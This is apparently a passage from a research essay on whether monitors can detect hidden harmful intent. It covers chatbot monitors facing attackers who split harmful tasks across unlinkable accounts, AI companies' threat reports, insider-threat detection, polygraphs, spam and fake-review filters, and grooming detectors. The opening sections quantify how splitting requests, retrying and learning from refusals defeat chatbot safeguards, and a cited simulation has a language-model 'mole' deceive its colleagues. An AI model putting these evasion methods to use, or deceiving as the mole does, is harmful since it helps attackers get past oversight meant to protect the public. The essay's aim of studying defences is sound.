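Unlike any real monitor, one policy had an exact list of which request supplied which piece. When it kept a single record for all users, it stopped every attack but also blocked between 22% and 25% of matched requests. When it kept a separate record for each set of requests that the service could link, it blocked no matched requests but stopped no attacks, because it could recognise the pieces without knowing who would combine them.

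Four of the other monitors were limited because they used a very small language model as a judge and showed it only the first 400 characters of each request. In almost all the matched requests, those characters contained background text but not the question. After the researchers removed the background text, the judges were close to chance at telling attackers' requests from matched ones. A larger judge might recognise more pieces, but the results for the policy with the exact list suggest that this wouldn't help much.

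A company might also reasonably choose a limit other than 1% on matched requests. In one simulated mix of traffic, matched requests made up 0.061% of all harmless requests. The policy with the exact list could then stop every attack while blocking about 16 in 100,000 harmless requests. Sun and colleagues object that including unrelated traffic makes a monitor seem to block few harmless requests, but doesn't help the people who need the blocked pieces.

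In biology, those people would mostly be researchers, and a company could offer them verified access, so the burden might be bearable. Making the exact list is harder, because a company would need one for attacks it hasn't thought of.

#### When harmless users are recognisable

Monitors do much better if the harmless requests come from stable, recognisable groups. Suppose one hospital's security team sends nearly all the harmless requests for one piece of a split task, week after week, from the same account. A monitor can then refuse the first request from any new account. The security team has only one request refused, while an attacker who uses a new account and tries only once doesn't get the piece.

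In this favourable case, the rule stopped every attack while blocking only about 0.8% of matched requests. If the harmless users also arrived on new accounts each time, the rule would have to block 17.5% of matched requests to stop every attack. Across random groupings between these extremes, the median attack success rate was 80% when the rule blocked 1% of matched requests.

Retries remove most of the advantage. Even with stable harmless groups, if a company blocks no more than 1% of matched requests, attackers succeed 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

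Attackers also learn from refusals. In another simulation, an attacker who always presented requests in the same way succeeded 47% of the time. One who used a standard learning algorithm, and knew only which requests had got through, succeeded 99.4% of the time. The company can't learn from refusals in the same way, because it can't tell whether it refused an attacker or a student.

### What the limits assume

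The proofs rely on several conditions, which real attackers and companies may not meet.

- The attacker can keep getting accounts that the company can't link to one another.
- Harmless people ask for every piece, and nothing visible separates their requests from the attacker's. If no harmless person wants some piece, the company can block it at no cost.
- Each piece belongs to only one harmful task. Overlap helps the company, since one block then disrupts several tasks. When tasks shared 80% of their pieces, the cost of stopping all of them fell from 17.5% of matched requests to 13.4%.
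- The attacker needs every piece and can get it only from this company. An attacker who can find a piece elsewhere does better than the formulas predict.
- The company decides whether to answer from the requests and what it knows about the accounts, and the attacker can use any answer it releases.

The first condition fails if the company can reliably link a person's sessions and accounts. It could do this using payment details, an account's reputation, or credentials that prove someone is a distinct person without revealing their name. Each of these methods reduces privacy or excludes some people.

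A company can also charge for new accounts. Suppose an attack has five pieces and the attacker needs two attempts at each, using a new account every time. At invented prices of ten cents and $50 per account, the ten accounts would cost $1 and $500 in total. The higher price would deter some attackers, though not the best funded, and many harmless users would leave.

The third option is to control how people use the answers. A company could run an agent's code in a closed environment, restrict which systems the agent can reach, or check what its work leads to. This suits coding agents much better than conversations about biology, where the user can take an answer to a laboratory.

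### How companies find accounts that belong together

Companies catch people who spread their work over several accounts. OpenAI (2025) disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025. These reports describe the links between accounts only briefly, but the evidence often came from outside the requests.

OpenAI (2025) traced one set of accounts that were developing malware to a Russian-speaking operator who hid behind proxy servers. It linked the accounts to criminal groups because it saw them posting evidence of their activities in the groups' Telegram channel. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a phishing case that overlapped with known threat groups, in which someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam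 Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and concerned a group in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and other scams.

Published posts sometimes reveal a network of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. Its operators wrote material for Rybar's own social media accounts and for X and Telegram accounts with no open connection to Rybar. OpenAI could see from public posts where some of its model's answers went, information that Sun and colleagues' ideal monitor lacks. It would not have this evidence if an attacker used the answers privately.

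Other people told the chatbot what they were doing or planning. The people behind an influence operation described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed the precautions they took to avoid discovery. Like the Florida man who described his plans to ChatGPT, they were more careful to hide their activities from other people than from the chatbot.

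In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, in which the attackers' software split the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues had noted in their earlier benchmark that Anthropic didn't specify how the attackers distributed the work between accounts, so the case is better evidence for connecting sessions than for connecting identities. The weapons developers whom Anthropic caught in 2026 had also split their work between sessions.

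These cases suggest that many attackers don't meet the first condition of the proofs, because they reuse email addresses, boast in public or attract another company's attention. The reports cover only attackers who were caught, so they can't show how common such carelessness is.

Even if a company linked all of an attacker's sessions and accounts on its own service, it would miss the work the attacker does elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company increasingly disrupted attackers who seemed to be using several AI models. One was a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may switch between models at different points in their work.

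Companies can fill some of this gap by sharing what they find, as WhatsApp and OpenAI did in the Cambodian case. Sharing evidence about an identified scam is fairly easy to defend. But to catch a task split between companies, they would have to share requests that look harmless, which means telling one another what many ordinary people ask.

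## What insider-threat detection shows

Linking accounts to a person is hard for a chatbot company but fairly easy for an employer, which issues its employees' accounts and can observe the same people for years. But the employer still doesn't know which employees intend harm. Security researchers call anyone with current or past authorised access to an organisation's systems an "insider", and they have spent decades trying to identify the insiders who will misuse that access. Some of those who do are troubled people who turn on their employer, and others calmly steal from it. The field is therefore the nearest thing to a natural experiment on whether the signs that identify troubled people also identify people hiding a plan.

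### The critical path

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) presents a model of how an employee comes to commit espionage, sabotage or violence. The model has four elements, which tend to occur in roughly this order.

1. Personal predispositions, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules, or ties to a hostile group.
2. Stressors, such as debt, a bad performance review or a death in the family.
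3. Concerning behaviour that other people can observe, such as arguments with colleagues, security violations or unreported foreign travel.
4. A poor response by the organisation, which may ignore the behaviour or handle it so harshly that the person becomes more dangerous.

Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying during the three years his wife was dying of cancer, soon after his mother's sudden death. Another case illustrates the fourth element. A company fired its chief information officer for monitoring executives' messages, and several years later he attacked its computers. He blamed the rude and angry way security staff had treated him.

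Risk grows as these factors accumulate, but a good response can take someone off the path. Shaw and Sellers suggest that investigators could give points for each factor and use the total to decide whom to examine first. They don't present the model as a way to predict crimes and acknowledge that the ability to do so is "not well established". Practitioners still use it. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* describes a later version that includes the steps by which insiders carry out their acts.

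Like OpenAI's distress training, the model looks for signs of trouble that build up over time. Some spies fit it. Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. But the model came from studying people who had already done harm, and many employees drink too much without betraying anyone.

### Saboteurs and fraudsters

The US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which studies computer security, collected insider cases for three reports, all titled *Insider Threat Study*. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined people who set out to damage an organisation or harm someone in it. Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues (2004) examined insiders at banks and other financial companies, most of whom wanted money. Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) examined newer cases from financial companies, nearly all of them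 fraud.

| | Keeney and colleagues | Randazzo and colleagues | Cummings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 49 incidents of sabotage | 23 incidents with 26 insiders; 15 were fraud | 67 by insiders and 13 by outsiders |
| Period | 1996–2002 | 1996–2002 | From 2005 |
| Motive | Revenge, at least in part, in 84% | Money for 81% | Mostly money |
| Had already worried someone | 80% | 39% (7 of the 18 with data) | No figure |
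| Event that set it off | Found in 92% | Too little information | No common event |
| How it came to light | Mostly irregular data or a system failure | Mostly manual checks and complaints | Audits 41%, complaints and colleagues 39%, software 6% |

Saboteurs were twice as likely as the financial insiders to have worried somebody beforehand. The gap may be wider if only fraud cases are counted, because four of the 26 financial insiders were saboteurs. The groups can't be reliably compared on how many people seemed disgruntled, because Randazzo and colleagues' figures for this are inconsistent. One of the financial insiders was a well-paid salesman who committed credit card fraud after ten years of outstanding service.

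In 76% of cases, the saboteurs took steps to conceal their identity, their actions or both, for instance by deleting records or creating secret accounts. But many of them did not hide their grievance. Fifty-eight percent had told others of negative feelings, a grievance or an interest in causing harm, and 20% had made a direct threat, nearly always to someone other than the target, as many mass shooters do. An employer who noticed the grievance could have watched the person more closely or dealt with the complaint without having to uncover what the person was concealing.

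The fraudsters gave their employers less to notice. In the 47 cases where Cummings and colleagues could reconstruct the dates, the insider had, on average, worked for the organisation for over five years before the fraud began, and the fraud then went undetected for almost 32 months. Some had money troubles or personal problems, but no single event, such as divorce or bankruptcy, regularly preceded the crime. Frauds that lasted at least 32 months cost $479,000 on average and shorter ones about $383,000, so the longer frauds took less each month, which may have helped the fraudsters avoid attention.

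Distress is an unreliable cue for a security monitor because people can fake it. In one fraud, an employee of a company that supplied card-payment terminals called a credit card company, pretending to be a distraught shop employee with a broken terminal. The help staff gave him the login information he needed, and he used it to credit his own card.

#### What the samples leave out

The two groups differ partly because Keeney and colleagues excluded people who mainly wanted money, which made those who remained more likely to be angry. A method tuned to angry employees would still miss many of the thieves.

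All three studies include only people who were caught, and Cummings and colleagues relied almost entirely on cases that ended in a conviction. The 32-month average excludes undiscovered frauds, so the true average is probably longer. The 6% for software could be too low, because if software stopped a fraud early, the loss might have been too small to prosecute and the case would never have reached the researchers. The researchers also had no information on detection for 45% of the cases, so the percentages come from about 44 cases.

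None of the studies had a comparison group of harmless employees. The behaviour that worried people before acts of sabotage included lateness, poor work and arguments, which are fairly common. If 20% of all employees behave like this (an invented figure), the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, for sabotage and 39/20, or about 2, for the financial cases. Where one employee in 1,000 is planning sabotage, seeing this behaviour in an employee would raise the chance that they are planning it to about four in 1,000. That might justify a conversation with a manager, but not much more.

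### Testing everyone for deception

An employer that can't wait for warning signs could give every employee a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. The US Department of Energy used such tests at its laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed them using a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, including 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy index (the same measure as AUC) of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence supports for screening.

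The first two rows give the council's figures for two thresholds, and the other rows follow from them.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Likelihood ratio of failing | 5 | 51 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | About 1 in 20 |
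| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

With the stricter standard for failing, the employer has only 41 people to investigate, but eight spies pass. The employer learns almost nothing from a pass, because the chance that an employee was a spy was already only 1 in 1,000 before the test. The council worried that officials would trust the results too much and relax other precautions for employees who passed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying. He also had a serious drinking problem, so the critical path fits him better than his polygraph results did.

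A doctor can follow a weak screening test with a more accurate one. The council found no such follow-up for the polygraph, so each of the 1,598 innocent people would need a full investigation. Many of them would presumably be anxious people, since fear of the test can produce the same bodily responses as lying.

These figures also apply only if the spies don't try to beat the test. The National Research Council based its accuracy estimates on people who weren't trained in countermeasures, which are deliberate efforts to alter the readings. People can consciously change every bodily response that the polygraph measures, and the council found enough research to suspect that they can learn to do it successfully. It couldn't establish whether examiners can spot them. If training let four of the eight spies pass at the more sensitive threshold, the employer would catch the other four and still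 have to investigate 1,598 innocent people.

The polygraph may still deter spies or prompt confessions, but it can do either without detecting lies. The council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one.

### A spy who checked the monitor

Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he spied on and off from November 1979 until his arrest in February 2001, two months before he had to retire.

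Hanssen was an adaptive attacker with unusually good access to the monitor. To find out whether anyone suspected him, he ran thousands of searches in the FBI's computer system for his own name and address and for the places where he left packages and signals for his handlers. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) describes how he also used the bureau's case system to follow the team hunting for the spy. He could read parts of the investigation itself, whereas a chatbot user can learn about a monitor only from its answers and refusals.

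His searches could have exposed him. The FBI didn't know where he left his packages, so searches for those places would have looked meaningless. But an agent who keeps looking up their own name in counter-espionage files is easy to recognise and has few good reasons to do so. The system could record such searches, though the bureau rarely used its audit function before the arrest.

An employer that could in principle link its records on an employee may not do so. The FBI also had no single place to compare what its departments knew about an employee. According to Route Fifty, auditors found in 2007 that the bureau still hadn't built a single automated store for employees' financial, health and security records.

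### Software that looks for unusual behaviour

Behavioural anomaly detection is meant to find someone like Hanssen even when investigators don't know what to search for. The software records what each employee does, such as when they log in, which files they open and how much they copy. It builds a profile of what is normal for that person, or for people in the same job, and scores new activity by how far it departs from that profile. Analysts then investigate the activity with the highest scores.

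The software detects unusual behavior, which may be harmless, such as changing teams, covering for a sick colleague or working through the night before a deadline. A fraud can also consist entirely of ordinary actions. For example, a payroll clerk who adds an invented employee takes the same steps as one who adds a real employee. In 87% of the incidents that Randazzo and colleagues studied, the insider used simple, legitimate commands.

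An insider can also change the profile. Suppose the software raises an alarm when someone opens over 25% more files than in the previous month. A person who starts at 100 files a month and increases the number by 20% every month will be opening about 890 after a year, without one alarm. The employer could compare each month with the first one instead, but then it would flag everyone whose job had grown. (All of these numbers are invented.)

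Insiders who commit fraud typically work honestly for five years first, which should help detection software by giving it a record of honest behaviour to compare later behaviour with. But if the employer installs the software after the fraud has begun, it will learn the fraud as normal behaviour.

#### Why artificial data make it look better

Real records of insider crimes are scarce and private, so researchers often test their software on artificial ones. The CERT programme distributes logs from an invented company. In one scenario, an employee who has never worked late or used a removable drive starts doing both, and uploads data to WikiLeaks.

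Software that looks for sudden changes should find the simulated insider, because the dataset's designers wrote a sudden change into that employee's behavior. The simulated colleagues may also behave more regularly than real ones, which leaves fewer harmless oddities to cause false positives. The insider follows a script, so they never slow down to avoid an alarm. Doing well on such data shows only that a detector can find the kind of insider the designers imagined. Tests of chatbot monitors on simulated attackers have the same limitation.

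Cummings and colleagues describe a better experiment at MITRE, an American research organisation. Staff volunteers played either malicious or harmless insiders and looked for similar information. Neither they nor the experimenters knew who was in which group. The two groups searched somewhat differently, which modestly supports the idea that intent shows in how people look for something, even when they want the same thing. But the volunteers were acting, and weren't risking their careers or freedom.

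### Tests against insiders who adapt

Work from 2026 has begun to model insiders who respond to surveillance, though mostly through simulations and mathematics. In *HBEE*, Ferrel (2026) built a simulated workplace whose employees were language models. In some runs, one employee was a mole instructed to adapt its behaviour and avoid discovery. Ferrel counted how many colleagues suspected each employee.

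The mole attracted less suspicion than a randomly chosen innocent employee. Ferrel reports the difference as −0.694 on a scale from −1 to 1, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.15. Choosing the most suspected employee would therefore have been a much worse way to find the mole than guessing. Ferrel also ranked the employees with anomaly detection, and telling the mole to adapt made no detectable difference to its rank. That is mildly encouraging, because the mole deceived its colleagues without making its recorded behaviour look more normal. But the mole's rank may have been unremarkable with or without the instruction, so the result doesn't show that the software would have caught it.

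Results from 40 simulated moles and 20 simulated innocent employees can't establish how people behave, but they are a reason to be wary of reports based on impressions. The simulated employees were forming opinions of one another, whereas colleagues and customers in real fraud cases often noticed something specific, such as missing money. Impressions are weaker evidence because a careful insider can make a good one more easily than they can replace the money.

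*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) is closer to the critical path. It criticises models in which insiders coolly weigh gains against the risk of being caught. Its own model updates an estimate of a person's state of mind after events such as an unwelcome reassignment, and detects insiders 1.7 to 4.5 days earlier than those models. A few days could matter a great deal when someone is copying files before resigning, but much less in a fraud that lasts 32 months. The guarantee of early detection assumes that evidence against a malicious insider tends to grow over time, which a careful insider tries to prevent.

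#### Decoys

Another approach is to plant a honeypot, something no honest employee needs, such as a fake password file, and record who accesses it. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models honeypots in systems that control physical equipment. A single threshold, K, sets the balance between catching malicious insiders and accusing harmless ones.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an employer investigates anyone who has touched a decoy in K different months. Each month, a malicious insider has a 30% chance of touching one, and a harmless employee has a 2% chance of doing so by accident. If the months are independent, the results after a year are as follows.

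| Months with contact before an investigation (K) | Malicious insiders investigated | Harmless employees investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 22% |
| 2 | 91% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.15% |

Flagging employees after two contacts instead of one loses few of the malicious insiders and spares about nine in ten of the harmless employees. Waiting works because the second contact is nearly as informative as the first, unlike a second outburst from someone having a bad month.

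An insider who learns where the decoys are can avoid them, and Hanssen might well have found out. *When Suspicion Adds Up* treats each insider as either malicious or harmless for the whole period, whereas Shaw and Sellers describe people who change. But a decoy doesn't depend on whether someone seems angry or calm, so it could catch both saboteurs and thieves.

### Evidence outside the insider's control

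Access that employees didn't need for their jobs was also a problem in many of the real cases, and an employer can remove it without inferring anyone's intent. One loan processor could edit all of her bank's loan records, including her own. She stole about $112,000 by repeatedly increasing the amount of her loans and withdrawing the difference. Cummings and colleagues think that limiting employees to the access they needed might have prevented several of the frauds they studied. They often saw employees accumulate privileges over years without anyone checking whether the privileges were still needed.

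Removing access works less well against someone who has prepared for it. Of the saboteurs, 31% attacked after their employer had disabled their access. Another 26% got in because a former employer had failed to disable it, and only 43% still had authorised access. Many used a colleague's password or a secret account. A chatbot company has a similar problem when someone it has banned opens a new account.

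Records are most useful for detecting insiders who can't alter them or choose who reads them. A currency trader who hid losses of over $600 million had written much of the software that his bank used to record and audit trades. The auditors became suspicious anyway, but they reported to his supervisor, who told them to stop raising concerns in case the trader quit. In other cases, managers altered customers' bank statements and delivered them by hand, supposedly as a courtesy. An audit caught a loan processor because she had removed required documents from a file.

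Regular audits are easier to avoid than surprise ones. One insider told Randazzo and colleagues that he knew accounts were checked most closely at the end of each month, quarter and year, so he committed his crimes at other times. Cummings and colleagues recommend both kinds of audit, with no exemption for senior staff. Managers' frauds lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 months for other employees' frauds.

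System logs were much more useful for identifying the culprit than for detecting the attack. Keeney and colleagues found that logs helped to identify 70% of saboteurs, but people outside the security staff noticed 71% of the attacks. A company that keeps good records can investigate quickly once somebody complains, even if its software did not detect the attack.

Reports by other people are useful because an insider can't stop customers from noticing that their money is gone, but someone has to act on those reports. A temporary bank employee stole 12 bags of deposits over three months. All 12 customers complained, but the bank began to investigate only after the last complaint. Friends and accomplices are a less promising source of reports. Somebody else knew at least part of the plan in 85% of the incidents that Randazzo and colleagues studied, but most of those people had taken part or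 stood to gain.

Chatbot companies rarely receive complaints as useful as the ones banks receive. A fraud victim may report a missing payment to the bank, and WhatsApp could tell OpenAI about a scam. But a poisoner's flatmate has nothing to report until someone has used the poison, and may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

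## What fraud and grooming detection shows

Insider crimes are too rare for researchers to measure how offenders respond when an employer installs a new detector. Spam, fake reviews and company reports are much more common, and software has been used to analyze them for years, so researchers can compare what their writers did before and after the software changed.

### Companies that learned which words to avoid

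Listed companies in the United States must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Many investors use software to score the tone of these reports, often by counting negative words. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether companies changed their wording to suit the software.

The test relies on two lists of negative words. The older list, from Harvard, was for general use, and almost three quarters of its negative words (such as "liability") aren't negative in a financial report. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list for financial documents, which became the leading one for software. If companies were writing for machines, they should have started avoiding words on the new list after 2011 but not words on the old one, and the companies with the most machine readers should have changed the most.

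Cao and colleagues estimated machine readership from the SEC's download records by looking for internet addresses that fetched reports in large batches. The companies with the most and the fewest machine downloads followed the same trend before 2011 and diverged afterwards. A one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads was associated with an extra fall of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the share of words from the new list, or about 5% of the average. In a report of 10,000 words, that is about ten fewer negative words out of roughly 200. Words from the Harvard list didn't become rarer, and by one estimate they became slightly more common, which suggests writers were swapping one negative word for another.

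The result held when Cao and colleagues controlled for restated accounts, restructurings and the forced departure of chief executives, which makes it less likely that companies just had less bad news to report as the financial crisis receded. Software that considers context can also change how people write. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that takes account of how words fit together in a sentence. Cao and colleagues found that companies whose investors were better equipped to use AI then wrote fewer sentences that BERT scores as negative.

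An effect of 5% is fairly small, perhaps because misleading investors can be expensive. Companies at high risk of lawsuits reduced their negative words less than others did, while companies about to raise money reduced them more. A chatbot user who pretends to be a chemistry teacher doesn't risk a shareholder lawsuit, so the effect may be larger for them.

Language models have also made persuasive writing much cheaper. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that a company can now produce a sophisticated description of its AI at about the same cost whether or not the technology exists, so investors can't tell from the quality of the description whether the company's expertise is real.

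### A filter and a spammer who respond to each other

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was an early formal treatment of this problem, which it models as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary is penalized for every change it makes, as in the game that Hardt and colleagues described about a decade later.

Their classifier was naive Bayes, then the standard spam filter, which multiplies the likelihood ratios of the words in a message as if the words were independent. Suppose that a message's sales talk puts the odds of spam at 100 to 1, and that the filter blocks anything above 5.5 to 1. The spammer adds words that are half as common in spam as in honest mail, such as "linguistics" on a linguists' mailing list. Each one halves the odds, so five of them reduce the odds to 100/32, or about 3 to 1, and the message gets through with its sales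 talk intact. (The odds of 100 to 1 and the ratio of one half are invented.)

Dalvi and colleagues built a second filter that accounts for these changes. When a message looks innocent, the filter identifies the spam messages that a spammer could have altered with little effort to produce it, and adds their probabilities to the chance that the message is spam. They tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer could add up to 20 words to each message or replace up to 20 with synonyms.

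| Filter and spammer | Spam missed, of 481 | Honest messages blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, words added | 481 | 2 |
| Second filter, words added | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Second filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter went from catching four fifths of the spam to catching none. The second filter recovered all of the loss when the spammer added words, but only part of it when the spammer used synonyms.

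That recovery depended on generous assumptions. The second filter's designers knew how undesirable each change was to the spammer and how the spammer would choose among them, while the spammer didn't know that the filter had changed. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows a classifier perfectly, and studied how an attacker might reverse-engineer one.

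When Dalvi and colleagues let a spammer and a filter keep responding to each other, the two never reached a stable state. The spammer added innocent words until the filter learned to associate them with spam, then dropped them. Once the filter stopped associating those words with spam, the spammer used them again. A company that retrains its monitor on last month's attacks could get into the same cycle.

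Fraudsters can adapt what they do as well as what they write. A later paper with a similar title, *Adversarial classification* (2018), gives the example of fraudsters who discover that a huge transaction attracts attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. They still get the money, but a monitor that adds up the transactions could detect them.

### Finding accounts that serve the same customers

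Sellers of fake reviews and followers have a harder time hiding than spammers, because their accounts have to review or follow paying customers. If a few hundred accounts serve the same few hundred customers, they create an unusually dense block of links. To look normal, the accounts can also review bestsellers or follow famous singers, which researchers call camouflage.

Hooi, Song and colleagues, in *FRAUDAR*, described a method in 2016 that finds these blocks despite the camouflage. It scores any group of accounts and products by adding up the weights of the links inside the group and dividing by the number of accounts and products in it:

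score = total weight of links inside the group / (accounts + products)

A link to a product with d reviews has a weight of 1/log(d + 5), so links to popular products count for less.

Suppose five fake accounts each review the same four products, which have no other reviews. Each product has five reviews, so each link has a weight of 1/log(10), or 0.434 with natural logarithms. The group has 20 links and nine members, so its score is 20 × 0.434 / 9, or 0.97.

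The five accounts then all review a bestseller with 10,000 reviews. Their links to the four obscure products haven't changed, so the original group still scores 0.97. Adding the bestseller to the group would add five links with a weight of only 0.109 each and lower the score to 0.92, so the method leaves it out. If every link had a weight of 1, adding the bestseller would raise the score from 2.2 to 2.5, and the method would put an innocent product in the suspicious group.

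Hooi and colleagues proved that camouflage cannot lower a fraudulent group's score, because the weight of a link between an account and a product depends on the product's popularity and not on what else the account has reviewed. If the weight depended on how active the account was, a fraudster could reduce it by adding reviews.

To avoid checking every possible group, the algorithm starts with all the accounts and products and keeps removing whichever contributes least weight. It then returns the highest-scoring group it has seen along the way. That group always scores at least half as much as the best group in the data, which limits how much fraud can be present:

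most fake links possible = 2 × (fake accounts + customers) × score found × log(fake accounts/λ + 5)

Here λ is the lowest share of fake links that any customer has. If the algorithm's best group scores 0.4 and λ is one half, then five accounts serving four customers can have at most 2 × 9 × 0.4 × log(15) links, or about 19. The 20 links in the example would exceed this, so the algorithm would have found a denser group.

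On data from the travel site TripAdvisor, the limit would require 50 fake accounts serving between 100 and 1,000 products to keep the density of their block below 2%. Two percent of 50 is one, so the average customer would get less than one fake review, which is hardly worth paying for.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The algorithm is guaranteed to find a dense group, but that group may be honest. Members of a book club who all review the same obscure novels could score higher than careful fraudsters. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that fraud much less dense than the densest normal group will probably go unnoticed.

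They also tried the method on a 2009 snapshot of Twitter with 1.47 billion links. It found 4,031 accounts that together had made 68% of the possible links to 4,313 others. In a sample of these followers, 57% had been deleted or suspended, or were judged fraudulent by reviewers who didn't know which accounts the method had picked. The figure was 25% for undetected accounts with similar numbers of followers. Many of the detected accounts had openly advertised services that sell followers, and Twitter had left those posts up for seven years. The other 43% of the sampled followers might have been innocent, or the reviewers might have had too little evidence to tell.

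*Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that fraudsters can still evade the method by coordinating less closely. In the example, 20 accounts could each write one review instead of five accounts writing four each. The customers would get the same 20 reviews, but the score would fall from 0.97 to 0.36. However, the fraudster would need four times as many accounts, whereas adding camouflage takes only a few extra clicks.

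A defence against one kind of camouflage may not work against another. *CAMERA* (2026), which describes a detector that combines text with links, found that methods for removing misleading links did well on Reddit data but poorly on other data, such as Instagram's. The paper attributes some of the difficulty of finding real fraudsters to text that hides their intent.

FRAUDAR works because the fraud has to happen on the site it monitors, whereas someone who splits a task between chatbot accounts can combine the answers elsewhere. The method would help a company find accounts that promote the same website or post the same propaganda, but it would not help find a poisoner with two accounts.

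### Adults who build trust with children

Online grooming, in which an adult builds an emotional connection with a child to abuse them, is probably the closest parallel to hidden intent in a chatbot conversation. The adult starts with ordinary questions and friendly remarks, any one of which could come from another child. Later they may ask about the child's parents, try to isolate the child from other people, present sexual acts as normal and propose a meeting.

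Researchers have few real grooming conversations to study, because many countries restrict the possession of sexual chats with children. Most have relied on Perverted Justice, an American group whose adult volunteers posed as children until 2019 and published their chats with people later convicted. A 2012 competition called PAN combined these chats with ordinary ones from public chat services, including sexual conversations between consenting adults. Of the 222,000 pieces of conversation in the combined data, 2.58% came from grooming chats.

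In *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) point out that the PAN data can't be used to measure how early a system would raise a warning. The organisers had split every chat at breaks of more than 25 minutes, dropped most of the long pieces, and left the rest out of order. Vogt and colleagues therefore brought in 497 complete grooming chats, averaging about 2,000 messages each, and kept PAN's harmless pieces for comparison.

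The system has two stages. Each time a new message arrives, a version of BERT classifies the latest 50 messages as grooming or not. The second stage raises a warning only when enough of the last ten classifications are positive, so that one odd passage doesn't trigger it. The best version found 96% of the grooming excerpts, and 82% of its positive results were correct. On complete grooming chats, it raised the warning after a median of 18 messages.

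This looks like strong evidence that a monitor can detect hidden intent early, but 18 messages may be too early to be plausible. In a subset of the chats where researchers had labelled each message, the 20th grooming message typically appeared about 90 messages in. All the grooming chats came from Perverted Justice and all the harmless ones from other sources, so the system may partly have learned to recognise how that group's volunteers and their targets talk. That would be the same kind of mistake as judging an attack by the length of the conversation.

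The decoys may also have been unlike real children. Vogt and colleagues cite research that found less coercion and extortion in these chats than in real grooming. They had no complete harmless chats, so they couldn't measure how often the system would wrongly flag someone over months of conversation. They wrote that their models weren't ready for real use.

Even if the published results are accurate, most conversations the system flags would be harmless if grooming is rare. About 11% of the test pieces were grooming, so the published figures imply that the system flagged about 2.6% of the harmless ones. It flagged 96% of the grooming pieces, which makes it about 37 times as likely to flag a grooming piece as a harmless one. If one conversation in 10,000 involved grooming (an invented figure), the system would raise about 270 false alarms for every grooming conversation it correctly flagged.

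Some early-warning methods stop checking a conversation once it seems safe, which an offender could exploit with a long, harmless opening. Vogt and colleagues' system never declares an ongoing conversation safe, and other monitors could be built the same way.

### How Roblox looks for groomers

Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, uses a system called Sentinel to look for early signs of grooming. The company described how Sentinel works when it released the software for others to use (Roblox, 2025).

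1. Sentinel collects text chat in one-minute snapshots and turns each message into a point in a mathematical space, as *PSYCHOPASS* did.
2. It compares the message with two collections. One comes from users with a long, clean record, and the other contains 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators had found child endangerment. A message closer to the second collection gets a higher risk score, and Sentinel discards messages that resemble neither.
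3. It follows each user's scores over time and looks for a pattern of rare, high-risk messages.
4. If the pattern is worrying enough, a trained analyst investigates. Many of these analysts used to work for the CIA or the FBI, and their decisions supply new examples.

"Where are you from?" resembles the harmful examples, but Roblox says that a single message like this isn't enough for a flag.

The third step uses skewness, a measure of how lopsided a set of numbers is. Suppose a groomer sends 95 messages with a risk score of 0.1 and five with a score of 0.9. The average is only 0.14, but the skewness is 4.1. If the groomer then adds 400 harmless messages that also score 0.1, the average falls to 0.11 and the skewness rises to 9.8. (The scores are invented, and Sentinel's actual calculation also corrects for how much a user writes.) Adding harmless messages therefore makes the groomer stand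 out more on this measure, whereas it helped attackers hide from the buffer of suspicious requests that Brown and colleagues tested.

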